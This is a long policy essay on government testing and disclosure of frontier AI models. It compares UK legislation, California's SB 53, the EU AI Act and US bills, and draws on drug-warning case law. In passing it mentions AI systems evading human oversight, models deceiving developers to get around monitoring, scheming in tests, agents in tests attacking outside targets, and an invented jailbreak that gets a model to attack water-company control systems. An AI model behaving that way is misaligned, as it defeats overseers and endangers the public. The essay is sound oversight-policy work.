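The rest of the statement was mostly about defense and preparation. The government would extend a program that uses frontier models to find flaws in its own software, and would plan how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm. It was also considering changing the cybersecurity bill so that organizations would report near misses and share lessons from AI incidents. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the changes would also cover loss of control, when an AI system evades human oversight.

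Narayan urged the companies not to release the system if they could not adequately control the risks, but no British law let him order them to withhold it.

In a speech the same day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised to legislate "wherever necessary" and compared the present with the Industrial Revolution. He said Parliament had passed laws to protect children in factories, but they achieved little until 1833, when it created a four-person inspectorate to enforce them. He used this example to argue that a government needs expert institutions as well as laws, and presented the institute as one.

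The comparison is a good one, but the institute has no right of entry and no duty to report in public. The 1833 act let the four inspectors enter a factory while it was working and required them to report regularly to the Home Secretary. Parliament printed those reports, and campaigners quoted them for decades. The institute does have far more expertise than the inspectors had.

### The new clause in the cybersecurity bill

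The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill updates rules that require operators of essential services, such as hospitals, power companies and water suppliers, to manage cyber risks and report serious incidents to a regulator. It also lets regulators designate important suppliers to those services. An AI model that runs inside a power company's software is a supplier's product like any other, although ministers had not designed the bill as an AI law.

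On 19 October the government tabled an amendment on AI. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to help the government understand how AI security incidents happen and stop them from recurring. Secondary legislation (detailed rules that ministers make under an act) and a consultation with industry would follow.

In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, a critical article on the website UnHerd, Smith (2026) reads the clause much more broadly. On her account, it would give the government wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and make them test their own models, with sanctions for those that refused. If a power company or data center used a model, the bill could cover both the model and its developer as critical suppliers.

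Both descriptions may be fair. Ministers often take a broad power for a narrow stated purpose, and a later minister can use it for other purposes. The practical effect will depend on the secondary legislation, which Parliament can normally approve or reject but not amend.

Regulating AI through essential services also affects which models officials could inspect. If a British hospital group uses last year's model from an American company, a regulator could have good grounds to inspect that model and perhaps its developer. It is less clear that the regulator could demand access to next month's model, which no hospital has used yet. If the final rules cover only models already in service, they will help officials investigate incidents, but the institute will depend on developers' goodwill for pre-launch testing as much as it does now.

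Smith also objected to the timing. The government introduced the clause at the last stage for substantial amendments, a week before the debate she expected to be the only real chance to examine it. The Commons did consider the Lords' amendments on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), which described the bill as still going through Parliament four days later. Her complaint has some force, since a power over the world's largest AI companies deserved more scrutiny than it could get as a late addition to a bill about something else.

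A power to inspect a company does not oblige anyone to publish what the inspectors find. Telecompaper reports that the government would restrict international sharing of information to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Officials in 35 other countries could therefore still receive information that British customers never see.

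Another part of the bill would require technology providers to notify their customers of significant cybersecurity incidents. Parliament could write a similar duty for test results, as a middle course between telling only officials and telling everyone. A hospital would then learn that testers had found a serious weakness in the model it uses, but the details would not be made public. Some customers would probably leak the news, so the arrangement would work best once the company had a fix.

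Alex Sobel, the Labour member of Parliament who chairs the human rights committee, had proposed a more drastic measure. *Alex Sobel's amendment* would allow regulations to give ministers "last-resort powers" to shut down data centers, or AI systems running in them, in an emergency. Narayan's October list of possible changes did not include such a power. The power would be useful against a dangerous model running on British computers, but would do little about one that people in Britain use from servers abroad. It would also let a minister stop a system without having any right to test it first.

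### *Guardrails for growth*

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made the most detailed British proposals on 18 November. It had launched its inquiry only five weeks earlier, after a hearing on 13 October. According to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), members first heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. They then put that evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finally questioned the institute and senior officials. The institute therefore answered questions in public, a month after Liam Byrne complained about its slow reply to his committee.

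The report lists ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. Four of them bear directly on testing:

- no statutory power to get access to models
- no independent verification of companies' safety claims
- no evidence of safety required before release
- no power to restrict or halt deployment

These gaps depend on one another. If the institute had only a right of access, it could test every model but could not stop a company from launching one it considered dangerous. A minister with only the power to halt a launch would have to act on whatever evidence reached them, much as the Commerce Department did when Amazon brought it the jailbreak of Fable 5. If evidence were required before release, the company would have to show that a model was safe enough, and the institute would no longer have to find a problem in whatever time it got. Officials could then use verification to check whether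 the company's evidence was reliable.

The committee wants government, "accountable to Parliament", to decide which risks society should accept and which safeguards companies must have. At present the company makes both decisions. The committee also lists the lack of an agreed definition of unacceptable harm as a gap, and this may be the hardest one to fill. A power to stop dangerous models is difficult to use fairly if nobody has said how dangerous is too dangerous. The nearest thing to a standard is the companies' own thresholds, which differ from one company to another.

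None of the ten gaps is specifically about telling the public what testers find. Incident reporting and evidence before release could both involve publication, but a government could fill either gap with a confidential document. A country could therefore adopt much of the committee's list without its citizens learning any more about a particular model.

The committee wrote that the institute's work had relied on voluntary cooperation and access to talent, and that both must be protected and strengthened. Protecting that cooperation is a reason to give any new powers to a separate regulator. Companies show the institute their unfinished safeguards partly because it cannot punish them for what it sees. If the same staff could issue fines, the companies' lawyers would want to approve every document first. British aviation separates the two roles, with the Air Accidents Investigation Branch investigating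 accidents and the Civil Aviation Authority making and enforcing the rules.

A new, separate regulator would need people who understand frontier models, and the institute has only about 100 of them. The regulator could get by with fewer if it ordered companies to hand over a model and asked the institute to test it. But companies would then be more guarded with the institute too, knowing that anything it learned might reach the regulator. Parliament would have to decide how much openness it was willing to lose in exchange for reliable access to models.

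### Would a law cost Britain access to new models?

Ministers have responded to calls for a national law by warning that Britain could lose access to new models as a result. Companies might delay or skip British launches, and the institute would then have a legal right to test models that were not on sale in Britain.

Smith supports this with figures from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. She attributes the British delays to regulatory friction. But Britain had no law on frontier models, so the 7% must have had some other cause, perhaps data protection rules or ordinary commercial choices. Even if the AI Act caused the whole difference between the UK and the EU, which is unlikely given the EU's many other digital laws, it would account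 for only about four more delayed or withheld releases in every hundred.

That comparison probably understates the risk of a British law a little. The EU has more than six times Britain's population, so a company that would accept a burdensome rule to sell there might not do so for Britain. The figures also don't distinguish short delays from permanent absences. A British law might therefore do somewhat more damage than the EU's has done, but the figures are not evidence that most new models would be unavailable in Britain.

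Losing even a few could weaken Britain's cyber defenses. British organizations depend on American and Chinese models, and increasingly use them for defense. Smith cites a flaw that someone had just found with OpenAI's tools in PHP, a programming language behind a large share of the world's websites. According to Narayan, the government's pilot projects used frontier AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 18 departments. If a company kept its best model out of Britain, British defenders would do without it while attackers in other countries might still have it.

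The warning is weakened by September's 17-day interruption in access, which happened under the voluntary system, with no British law in force. A British legal duty would have left the companies facing conflicting demands from two governments, and some might well have obeyed Washington and postponed their British launch. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee itself notes that most developers of the most advanced models are headquartered in the United States or China, outside Britain's jurisdiction. A law would therefore strengthen Britain's bargaining position and penalize companies that sell there without cooperating, but it would not guarantee access to every model.

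The risk that a law would keep models out of Britain depends on its design. A law that required a copy of the model a few weeks before a British launch, and set a deadline for the tests, would add little delay for a company that already gives the institute early access. A law that required official approval, with no deadline, would be much more likely to keep models out. Requiring the institute to publish a short summary after a launch would carry the least risk, because it would not delay the launch, though a company might dislike the contents.

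### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The act is mainly concerned with catastrophic risk, which it defines roughly as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.

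A large developer has to publish a framework explaining how it assesses and manages such risks, and then follow it. When it deploys a new frontier model, or before, it must publish a report that includes:

- a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk
- the results of those assessments
- how far outside evaluators took part

The last item resembles item VIII of the Seoul commitments, without the words "if at all". The deadline matters as much as the contents, because customers get the information on launch day rather than weeks later.

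California lets companies redact their publications to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The Seoul text allows similar redactions, but California also requires a company to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and to keep the full version for five years. Readers can then see that something is missing, and a court could later examine what was removed.

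Other information goes only to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers send it summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, which could include models the public has never heard of. Frontier developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. California's public records law does not apply to these reports. From 2027 the office must publish an anonymous, combined summary of the incidents each year, but customers will be unable to tell which product was involved, as with the UK institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

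The definition of an incident is also fairly narrow. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke that behavior and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Lawyers could dispute whether the attack on Hugging Face met the definition, since it physically hurt nobody and began in a test, though not one meant to provoke deception.

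SB 53 gives officials no right to examine a model and no power to delay its release. California's attorney general can sue a company that fails to publish, makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk or breaks its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. Because officials cannot test a model, they will struggle to discover that a company's published results are false. They would mostly have to rely on outside researchers or on employees who come forward, whom the act protects from retaliation.

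### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

Under the EU's AI Act, the strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Companies must evaluate these models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

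A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out how a company can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the act and show by other means that it does.

Under the code, a company gives the AI Office its safety framework and a detailed report on each model, normally by the time it puts the model on the market. The report explains why the company considers the risks acceptable, so at least one set of officials now routinely receives that reasoning. The company must also use independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find qualified evaluators.

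The public is entitled to much less. Signatories have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as is necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove commercially sensitive information. A company that thinks publication is unnecessary can reasonably argue that it doesn't have to publish anything, at least until the AI Office disagrees. The act does require every developer of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training data, but that is more useful to copyright holders than to someone worried about hacking.

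The AI Office has powers that the UK institute lacks. It can demand documents, and if those are not enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can require access to the model through the company's online interface, or access to its source code. It can then require the company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

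The act does not require the AI Office to approve a model before launch, so officials may receive the report on launch day. It also does not require the office to publish its test results. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, but being listed shows only that a model is powerful enough to qualify.

| | California | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Companies must publish | Safety framework, and risk results and the role of outside evaluators for each new model | Summary of training data, and safety summaries where "necessary" |
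| Only officials receive | Incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use | Full framework, full model report and incident reports |
| Officials may | Sue for up to $1 million per violation | Demand documents, test the model, have it restricted or withdrawn, and impose fines |
| Officials must publish | Yearly anonymous summary of incidents, from 2027 | List of models with systemic risk, but no test results |

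### Access without publication, and publication without access

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, before any of these duties applied, but the release is a useful test of both laws. If SB 53 had been in force and covered the model, Google would have had to publish its risk results by 25 March and say how far outsiders had taken part in assessing the risks. Google might have argued that an "experimental" release did not count, since the act exempts models that a company shares mainly for development or evaluation, but that argument is weak for a model open to every free user. California's officials could not have checked Google's results, however, and could not have delayed the launch if the results had looked worrying.

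Under the EU's code, Google would normally have had to give the AI Office a full report on Gemini 2.5 Pro by launch day. Officials could have read about the hacking threshold the model had crossed, asked for access and run their own tests, all without telling the public what they found. European customers might have seen a summary, at a time and in a form that depended largely on Google. Under California's law, the public would have learned more than it did, but no official could have verified the information.

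Compulsory access can even make publication harder, because legislators who force companies to hand over secrets usually promise to protect those secrets. The EU act requires the Commission to maintain confidentiality, and California exempts incident reports from public records requests. The American and British institutes' 2024 report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which included embarrassing jailbreak results, came from a voluntary arrangement. A tester with a right of access but a strict duty of confidentiality might have been unable to publish it.

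Legislators can avoid this by writing both duties at once. British rules could let a regulator obtain a model before launch and require a short public summary afterward, with the methods of attack removed. The company could request redactions on stated grounds, as in California, and someone else would rule on the requests. The two duties would not depend on each other, so Parliament could also pass the publication duty alone and apply it to tests the institute already runs.

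### Bills in the US Congress

American legislators have tried since 2024 to give the US institute a legal basis. That year a Senate committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have formally established the institute within NIST. A House committee approved the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, which would have created a similar center at NIST. Both bills relied on voluntary cooperation with companies, and Congress passed neither.

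A law of this kind would have made the institute harder to dismantle or move, and its staff could have cited the mission it gave them when the White House told them to stay out of meetings. It would not have required a company to hand over a model. Its wording would have determined whether it prevented the 2026 halt to publication, because officials can comply with a general mission to study AI risks without publishing anything about a particular model.

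Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a tougher law in 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require companies to take part in a Department of Energy testing program before deploying an advanced system, and would fine those that deployed one without complying at least $1 million a day. The department would give each company a formal report on its results. Some of the testing would be classified, so although the government would have a strong right of access, the bill offers little assurance that the public would see the findings.

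A newer proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would have federal agencies define and publish, within six months, hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. Independent examiners inside the companies would check that the safeguards were in place. The proposal models this arrangement on federal oversight of large banks and nuclear power plants, where inspectors have deep access. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission routinely publishes its inspection reports on named plants, but bank examiners' ratings are confidential, and a bank generally may not reveal its own.

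## Whether a tester without legal powers can stand in for the public

The main cases differ in who learned what and when, who could act on it, what the public learned, and whether anyone outside could check.

| Case | Who learned what, and when | Who could act | What the public learned | Could outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, 2024 | Developer and both institutes, before launch | Developer | Detailed scores, 28 and 13 days after launch | Partly, by rerunning the public tests |
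| Models in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, 2025 | Developers and the UK institute, at various times | Developers | Combined or anonymous results | Not for any one product |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Google before launch, the UK institute afterward | Google | Google's own fuller results after 34 days, nothing from the institute | No |
| ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | US institute found flaws after launch and told OpenAI | OpenAI, which fixed them in one business day | OpenAI's account, about two months later | No |
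| Fable 5, 2026 | Anthropic, the UK institute and the US government before launch, the Treasury secretary after it | Anthropic, and the Commerce Department through export controls | UK institute's interim findings on launch day, no American results | Partly, from other testers' results |
| GPT-5.6, 2026 | OpenAI and both institutes, before the general release | OpenAI, under pressure from the White House | UK findings in OpenAI's system card, no American results | Hardly |

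In all of these cases, the developer could stop the release but no institute could. The Commerce Department stopped one release, using powers that Congress had written to regulate trade.

The cases differ most in how much the public learned, which had little to do with how dangerous the model was and seems to have depended more on politics and the companies' wishes. The most detailed official reports on American models are still those on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, although Mythos 5 is far better at hacking than either. Even the first American agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

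### Reasons to tell an institute instead of the public

Publishing some findings would help attackers, and so would publishing some of the tests themselves. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes a request to EquiStamp, an evaluation company, for a harder hacking test in which models would find and exploit serious software flaws that nobody has made public. The company's chief executive, Chris Canal, said it would have to buy information about such flaws, some of which would cost $50,000 to $100,000. Publishing that test would give readers ways into real software, which is a decisive reason to keep it secret.

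The case for secrecy is much weaker for a general verdict, except when only one model on sale could really help someone make a biological weapon. Naming that model would tell a would-be attacker which one to use. But a product whose dangers are too serious to disclose probably shouldn't be on sale at all. The institute would need the power to stop the sale, which it doesn't have, and secrecy would be a poor substitute.

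Experts can also judge results that most people can't. *The AI Eval Political Economy*, an essay Leicht wrote when o1 was new, points out that people read the same result in opposite ways. If a model schemes against its users in a test, a worried reader sees a dangerous ability, while a skeptic sees a model doing what the testers prompted. An institute's staff know how the test worked and are less likely to make either mistake.

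Few people can interpret a model's test results, but they can still benefit when others do, just as they benefit when journalists, academics and insurers read clinical trials. Epoch AI, for example, used the UK institute's published scores when it reviewed Mythos. Expertise also doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable. A scientist may be the best person to estimate the chance that a model will help someone attack a town's water supply, but is no better placed than the residents to decide whether to accept that risk.

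The most practical argument for secrecy is that companies grant early access only in confidence. If an institute published everything it found, companies might refuse it access, and then neither the government nor the public would learn of the risks. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) also warn in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that a legal obligation to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously.

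This is a good reason for confidentiality before a launch, but companies seem willing to accept a fair amount of publication afterward. Anthropic kept working with both institutes after they published embarrassing jailbreak results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and OpenAI and Anthropic later renewed their agreements with the US institute. Nobody outside the companies knows how much more they would accept. A bad report could also hurt a company more now than in 2024, when far fewer businesses depended on these models.

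Finally, citizens already accept that their elected government keeps military and intelligence secrets on their behalf, but an AI institute lacks a defence ministry's powers to act on what it knows. Voters also can't judge how ministers handled a warning if they never hear of it. And many of the people at risk, such as a Brazilian whose bank is hacked with an American model, can't vote out the officials in London or Washington who knew what the model could do.

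One compromise would be to oversee the UK institute the way Parliament oversees the intelligence agencies. The Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members come from both houses, examines secret material and publishes reports with the sensitive passages removed. A similar committee could see the institute's confidential findings and tell the public whether ministers had responded sensibly. Ordinary select committees can question the institute but do not appear to routinely see its findings on particular models.

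### What people lose when only the institute knows

An institute that receives a warning need not act on it or publish it. Sometimes this does no harm, as when OpenAI quickly fixed the flaws in ChatGPT Agent. It becomes a problem when a company decides not to fix something, because the institute can repeat its advice or tell a minister but has no authority to go further. Even among published findings, the Belfer Center researchers found only one that led to binding government action.

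Leicht worries that each time a company releases a model despite alarming results, and nothing follows, people become more used to ignoring such results. If the model then causes no disaster, skeptics can cite that as a reason to dismiss the next warning. Leicht proposes that evaluations end in a clear recommendation, ranging from "don't release this at all" to release without limits. Somebody should also state whether a finding concerns the current model or only where the technology is heading.

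The institutes could make such recommendations without new powers, but they have avoided doing so. A recommendation would make it obvious when a company had ignored an institute's advice. That would help the public, but the institute might well lose its access as a result.

An institute can also lose its ability to publish or its access to models, as the American halt to publication and the UK institute's 17 days without new models showed. Legislation would give partial protection. A legislature can still repeal a law or cut a budget, but it would have to do so in public, whereas people learned of the order to stop publishing American test results from a newspaper citing unnamed sources.

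Until the institute or the company discloses a test result, those at risk also can't object, protect themselves or apply pressure. Most people would do nothing with a result, and it would be unfair to expect them to study one, but a few are well placed to act on it. A council's IT manager who learns that a new model can break into weakly defended networks can bring forward security updates. A large bank can ask for a fix before it signs a contract.

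Reassuring the public that a model was tested without saying what the tests found could be worse than having no tester. A customer who believes the government has checked a model may take fewer precautions, and a company accused of carelessness can point to the test in its defense. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach to outside evaluation will lead to meaningful oversight. For now, the fixes the institutes have prompted probably outweigh any false comfort, but that could change if a company advertised its tests and ignored the findings.

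### The learned intermediary

American courts have spent decades deciding when a company that knows about a danger can tell an expert instead of the person at risk. A manufacturer normally has to warn the people who use its product. With prescription drugs and many medical devices, it can warn the doctor instead. Lawyers call the doctor a "learned intermediary". The rule does not cover AI testing, but the courts' reasons for it make a useful comparison.

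In *Himes v. Somatics, LLC*, Groban (2024) gave the California Supreme Court's reasons for letting drug warnings go to doctors instead of patients. Doctors understand a drug's risks better than patients do, and they know the particular patient's needs. A doctor who receives a warning also has a duty to pass on whatever the patient needs to make an informed choice, and the patient can sue a doctor who doesn't. And because a patient normally can't get the drug without a prescription, the doctor has control over its use.

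An institute's opinion that a model's risks are acceptable doesn't show that an informed customer would have accepted them. This follows the reasoning of a court ruling on medical warnings. Michelle Himes said that 26 sessions of electroconvulsive therapy had caused permanent brain damage and memory loss, and she sued the manufacturer for failing to warn her doctor properly. Her doctor would have recommended the treatment even with a stronger warning. The court ruled that she could still show that the poor warning had caused her injury if she proved that the doctor would have passed on a better one and that a prudent person in her position would then have refused the treatment.

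#### Mass vaccination

Courts have refused to apply the rule where no doctor exercises judgment for each patient. In 1963, Glynn Davis, a 39-year-old man, took a polio vaccine at a community clinic in Montana and was soon paralyzed from the waist down. The manufacturer, Wyeth, had told the medical society that ran the clinics about a small risk to adults. The society went ahead, and a pharmacist who had not read the warning gave out the vaccine.

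In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (Merrill, 1968), a federal appeals court ruled that Wyeth had not done enough. Wyeth could not decide for everyone that the risk was worth taking, or leave that decision to the society. It had to warn people itself or oblige the society to warn them. Wyeth argued that a risk of less than one in a million was too small to matter. The court replied that an adult in Davis's area had about the same chance of catching polio naturally, so he had a real choice to make.

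The court required a warning even though federal officials had done much more than either AI institute can do. They had licensed the vaccine, tested the batch that Davis received and authorized its release.

In a later case, *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories*, the company had warned a government body. Wyeth sold polio vaccine to the Texas health department with a printed warning in the package. In 1970, a nurse at a county clinic gave the vaccine to eight-month-old Anita Reyes, who developed polio about two weeks later. The nurse had read the warning, but the clinic's nurses did not pass such warnings on to families. Judge Wisdom held that Wyeth should have warned the family or made sure the department did, because it knew, or should have known, that public clinics gave the vaccine to everyone who came without anyone weighing each person's risk.

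#### Direct advertising

New Jersey's highest court added another exception in 1999, for drugs that manufacturers advertise directly to patients. *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories Inc* concerned the contraceptive Norplant. One traditional reason for relying on doctors was that manufacturers had no good way of reaching patients. The court found this unconvincing because drug companies had spent $1.3 billion on advertising to consumers in 1998. It also cited a survey of 1,000 patients in which only a third had heard about their drugs' dangerous side effects from their doctors. Some other courts have declined to follow New Jersey.

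| Ground or exception | In medicine | For the AI institutes |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | The doctor understands the drug and the patient | They understand the model but not each customer's situation |
| Duty | The doctor must inform the patient, who can sue | No known duty to inform customers, and no obvious way for a customer to sue |
| Control over use | The doctor decides whether to prescribe | They cannot stop a release or a sale |
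| Exception for mass vaccination | Nobody weighs the risk for each person, so the manufacturer must see that warnings arrive | Companies release models to millions of people, and no expert advises each one |
| Exception for direct advertising | The manufacturer can reach patients, so it must warn them | Companies advertise to the public and can put a warning on every user's screen |

The institutes have only part of the expertise that justifies relying on a doctor, and they lack a doctor's duty and control. Both exceptions also fit the way companies sell AI quite well. By the courts' reasoning about drugs, a company that told an institute about a risk would also have to make sure that the institute warned the people at risk.

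#### Where the analogy fails

The main limit of this comparison is that an AI model can harm people who don't use it. A patient who takes a drug bears most of the risk, but a family that loses its electricity in a cyber-attack may never have used the model that helped the attacker, and can't protect itself by declining to use it. A warning therefore helps such bystanders less than it helped Davis, and they have a greater need for someone with the power to stop the release.

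A drug warning also rarely helps anyone commit a crime, so the courts did not have to weigh that danger against a patient's right to know. Under American state law, the doctrine determines who pays after an injury. These cases do not show that a court would hold an AI company liable for sharing information privately with an institute, or that either institute has agreed to act as an intermediary.

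### Why publishing more is not enough

Public information does not always reach the people who need it. The Surgeon General had issued a statement about the vaccine's risk six months before Davis took it, but Davis relied on the clinic's posters, which did not mention the risk.

In their 2007 book *Full Disclosure*, Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil concluded that disclosure works best at changing behavior when people get the information as part of a decision they already make, and when the organization that disclosed it notices their choices and improves. Restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles fit this description. A diner sees the grade in the window before going in, and the owner of a restaurant with a C can see customers walking past.

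Few people read a long system card before opening a chatbot, whereas diners can see a restaurant's letter grade in its window. Many people also can't choose the model because their employer chose it. The best place for an institute's findings may be the forms that businesses and public bodies fill in when they buy software. A hospital trust that had to record whether a model had any unresolved serious findings would have to ask the company, and the company would notice if the answer cost it sales.

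Market pressure can also push companies in the wrong direction. Strong safeguards sometimes block harmless requests, as Anthropic's new classifier did with ordinary programming work. A customer who reads that one model's hacking safeguards are weak may prefer it, because it will interrupt less and the danger falls mainly on other people. Market pressure is therefore more reliable for risks to the customer, such as a hijacked AI agent, than for risks to strangers. Strangers would have to rely more on journalists, insurers and legislators to act on the same information.

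The philosopher O'Neill argues in *Trust and Transparency*, one of her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, that transparency destroys secrecy but may not limit deception. In a passage quoted in *Transparency is Surveillance*, by the philosopher Nguyen, she warns that people who know their words will become public "may massage the truth" or write bland, uninformative reports. Nguyen adds that experts who must justify themselves to the public may favor reasons that are easy to explain over better ones.

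Google's public statement about testing Gemini 2.5 gives them some support, since it left out how late the UK institute had received the model. An institute faces a slightly different danger. A tester might write privately to a company, "We broke this in an hour and don't trust your fix". If the message were going to be published, a manager might make it vaguer, and the company's engineers would lose a useful warning.

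This is a good reason not to publish an institute's working correspondence. It is a weaker objection to a separate public summary with fixed headings, because dates and numbers are harder to make vague. O'Neill does not recommend secrecy either. According to REF's *O'Neill 1*, an account of the research behind the lectures, she thinks that no general mechanism can tell people whom to trust and that they have to assess particular reasons for suspicion in context. To do that for an AI test, people need checkable facts, such as how long the testers had and whether they tried the fix, and would get little help from a general promise of openness.

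### What to publish and what to hold back

Disclosure can fall between telling everyone everything and telling only officials. Kolt and colleagues propose giving different information to different recipients. Only governments would receive details of how a company trains its models. Risk assessments, descriptions of safeguards and information about incidents would also go to independent experts and to other developers that shared their own.

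They list four things that a government recipient needs:

- security good enough to protect the information
- the technical competence to understand it
- the resources and legal authority to respond
- the independence to respond impartially

They name both AI institutes as important recipients, but note that governments would need time and talent to develop these qualities. Neither institute has the legal authority. The UK institute now clearly has the competence and takes security seriously, although agents in its own tests attacked outside targets in July 2026. The US institute has skilled staff but little money, and the halt to its publications makes its independence doubtful.

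This scheme, which several people connected with Google DeepMind helped write, does not include the general public as a separate recipient. Independent experts could inform the public if their confidentiality terms allowed it, but the paper does not require that. Including the public would take only one more layer, containing the least dangerous information.

| Information | What the public would get on launch day | What would stay confidential |
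|---|---|---|
| Scope | Dates, length of access, risks tested, version of the model | Private test questions |
| Headline results | Main abilities found, and roughly how much effort it took to defeat the safeguards | Prompts, attack steps, laboratory methods |
| Unresolved findings | Number, broad type and severity | How to exploit them |
| Reasons for release | The company's explanation of why it accepted the remaining risk | Trade secrets |

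The institute would write the first three parts and the company the last. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter, signed by experts, proposes something similar for evaluators who work inside companies. These evaluators would publish their findings and evidence after a time-limited redaction process, in which companies could remove material only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. The letter describes such evaluations as a complement to public transparency, not a replacement for it. It also asks that evaluators be able to speak freely to a company's board, which would be useful even to a tester with no legal powers, because a board can stop a launch.

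One objection is that announcing an unresolved finding shows attackers where to look. The institute could reduce this risk by describing the finding broadly, for example as "a serious weakness in the hacking safeguards." If even a broad description would point to the flaw, the institute could delay that part of the summary. The delay would need a fixed limit, because otherwise a company could keep a finding secret by never fixing it.

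Readers might also misunderstand the number of findings. Suppose one company gives the institute ten weeks and every internal document, and the testers find 14 serious problems. Another gives it three days, and they find two. The count alone would make the second company look safer and give the first a reason to allow less access next time. The summary would therefore have to state the length and depth of the test beside the count.

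The hardest objection is still that companies might withdraw. A company that accepts these terms alone may lose sales to a rival that refuses them. Kolt and colleagues describe the same problem with voluntary reporting and suggest that developers commit together in advance, perhaps with a deposit refunded as they take part in good faith. Only a very large deposit is likely to worry companies this rich. A public list of the developers that had accepted the terms might work better, since big customers could then ask the others why they had not.

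### A serious finding ten days before release

An invented case shows what difference publication and legal powers could each make. A company plans to release a model on 20 May. On 10 May an institute finds a jailbreak that works in six of ten attempts and gets the model to attack industrial control systems of the kind water companies use. The company's engineers can block the most obvious form of the jailbreak in four days, but a full repair will take until 31 May, so launching on time would leave the weakness open for 11 days. A competitor is due to launch on 25 May.

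| Arrangement | Who decides whether to wait | What a water company learns by 20 May |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential voluntary testing | The AI company | Nothing |
| Voluntary testing with publication | The AI company, knowing that the public will hear of the finding | If the model is out, that it has a serious unresolved weakness in its hacking safeguards |
| Statutory testing in secret | An official | Nothing |
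| Statutory testing with a duty to publish | An official, who must give reasons | Either that the launch is postponed, or that the weakness remains and why the official allowed the launch |

Under confidential voluntary testing, the company's managers weigh the disadvantage of launching after their competitor against a danger that few outsiders know about. Careful managers wait until 31 May, but less careful ones add the partial fix, launch on time and mention in the system card that a government institute tested the model. The institute can protest, and a minister may call the chief executive. If that fails, the institute probably can't warn the water company without breaking its agreement.

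With publication, the managers know on 10 May that a launch on the 20th will come with an official summary listing an unresolved serious finding. Journalists and some large customers will ask about it, which makes waiting more attractive. The company may still launch, since most of its customers don't run waterworks and the danger is to other people. If it does, the water company can switch off remote access to its controls for 11 days and watch its network more closely. But attackers also learn that a weakness exists, and some will start looking for it. The AI company may also respond by giving the institute only a weekend with its next model.

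Secret statutory testing could protect more people. An official could order the AI company to wait until 31 May, or to launch the model with its hacking abilities restricted. Every water company would then be safer, including those whose staff would never have read a summary. But the official might misjudge the risk, or a minister who wanted to please the AI company might overrule them. The model would then go on sale with the same weakness as under confidential voluntary testing, and outsiders wouldn't know that anyone had made a decision.

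A duty to publish would make that kind of failure visible. An official who let the launch go ahead would have to defend the decision in public, and one who delayed it would have to give reasons that the company could challenge. But ten days is a short time for a careful decision, and officials who fear public blame may delay models that are safe enough. Companies would also be more guarded with testers whose findings could stop a launch, so the institute might not have found the jailbreak by 10 May.

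In a case like this, where the victims can do little for themselves, statutory testing in secret would protect people better than voluntary testing with publication if officials usually acted on serious findings. But if officials usually let launches go ahead, even an 11-day warning would help the water company more. The public record doesn't show which is more likely, because governments have had few such powers to use.
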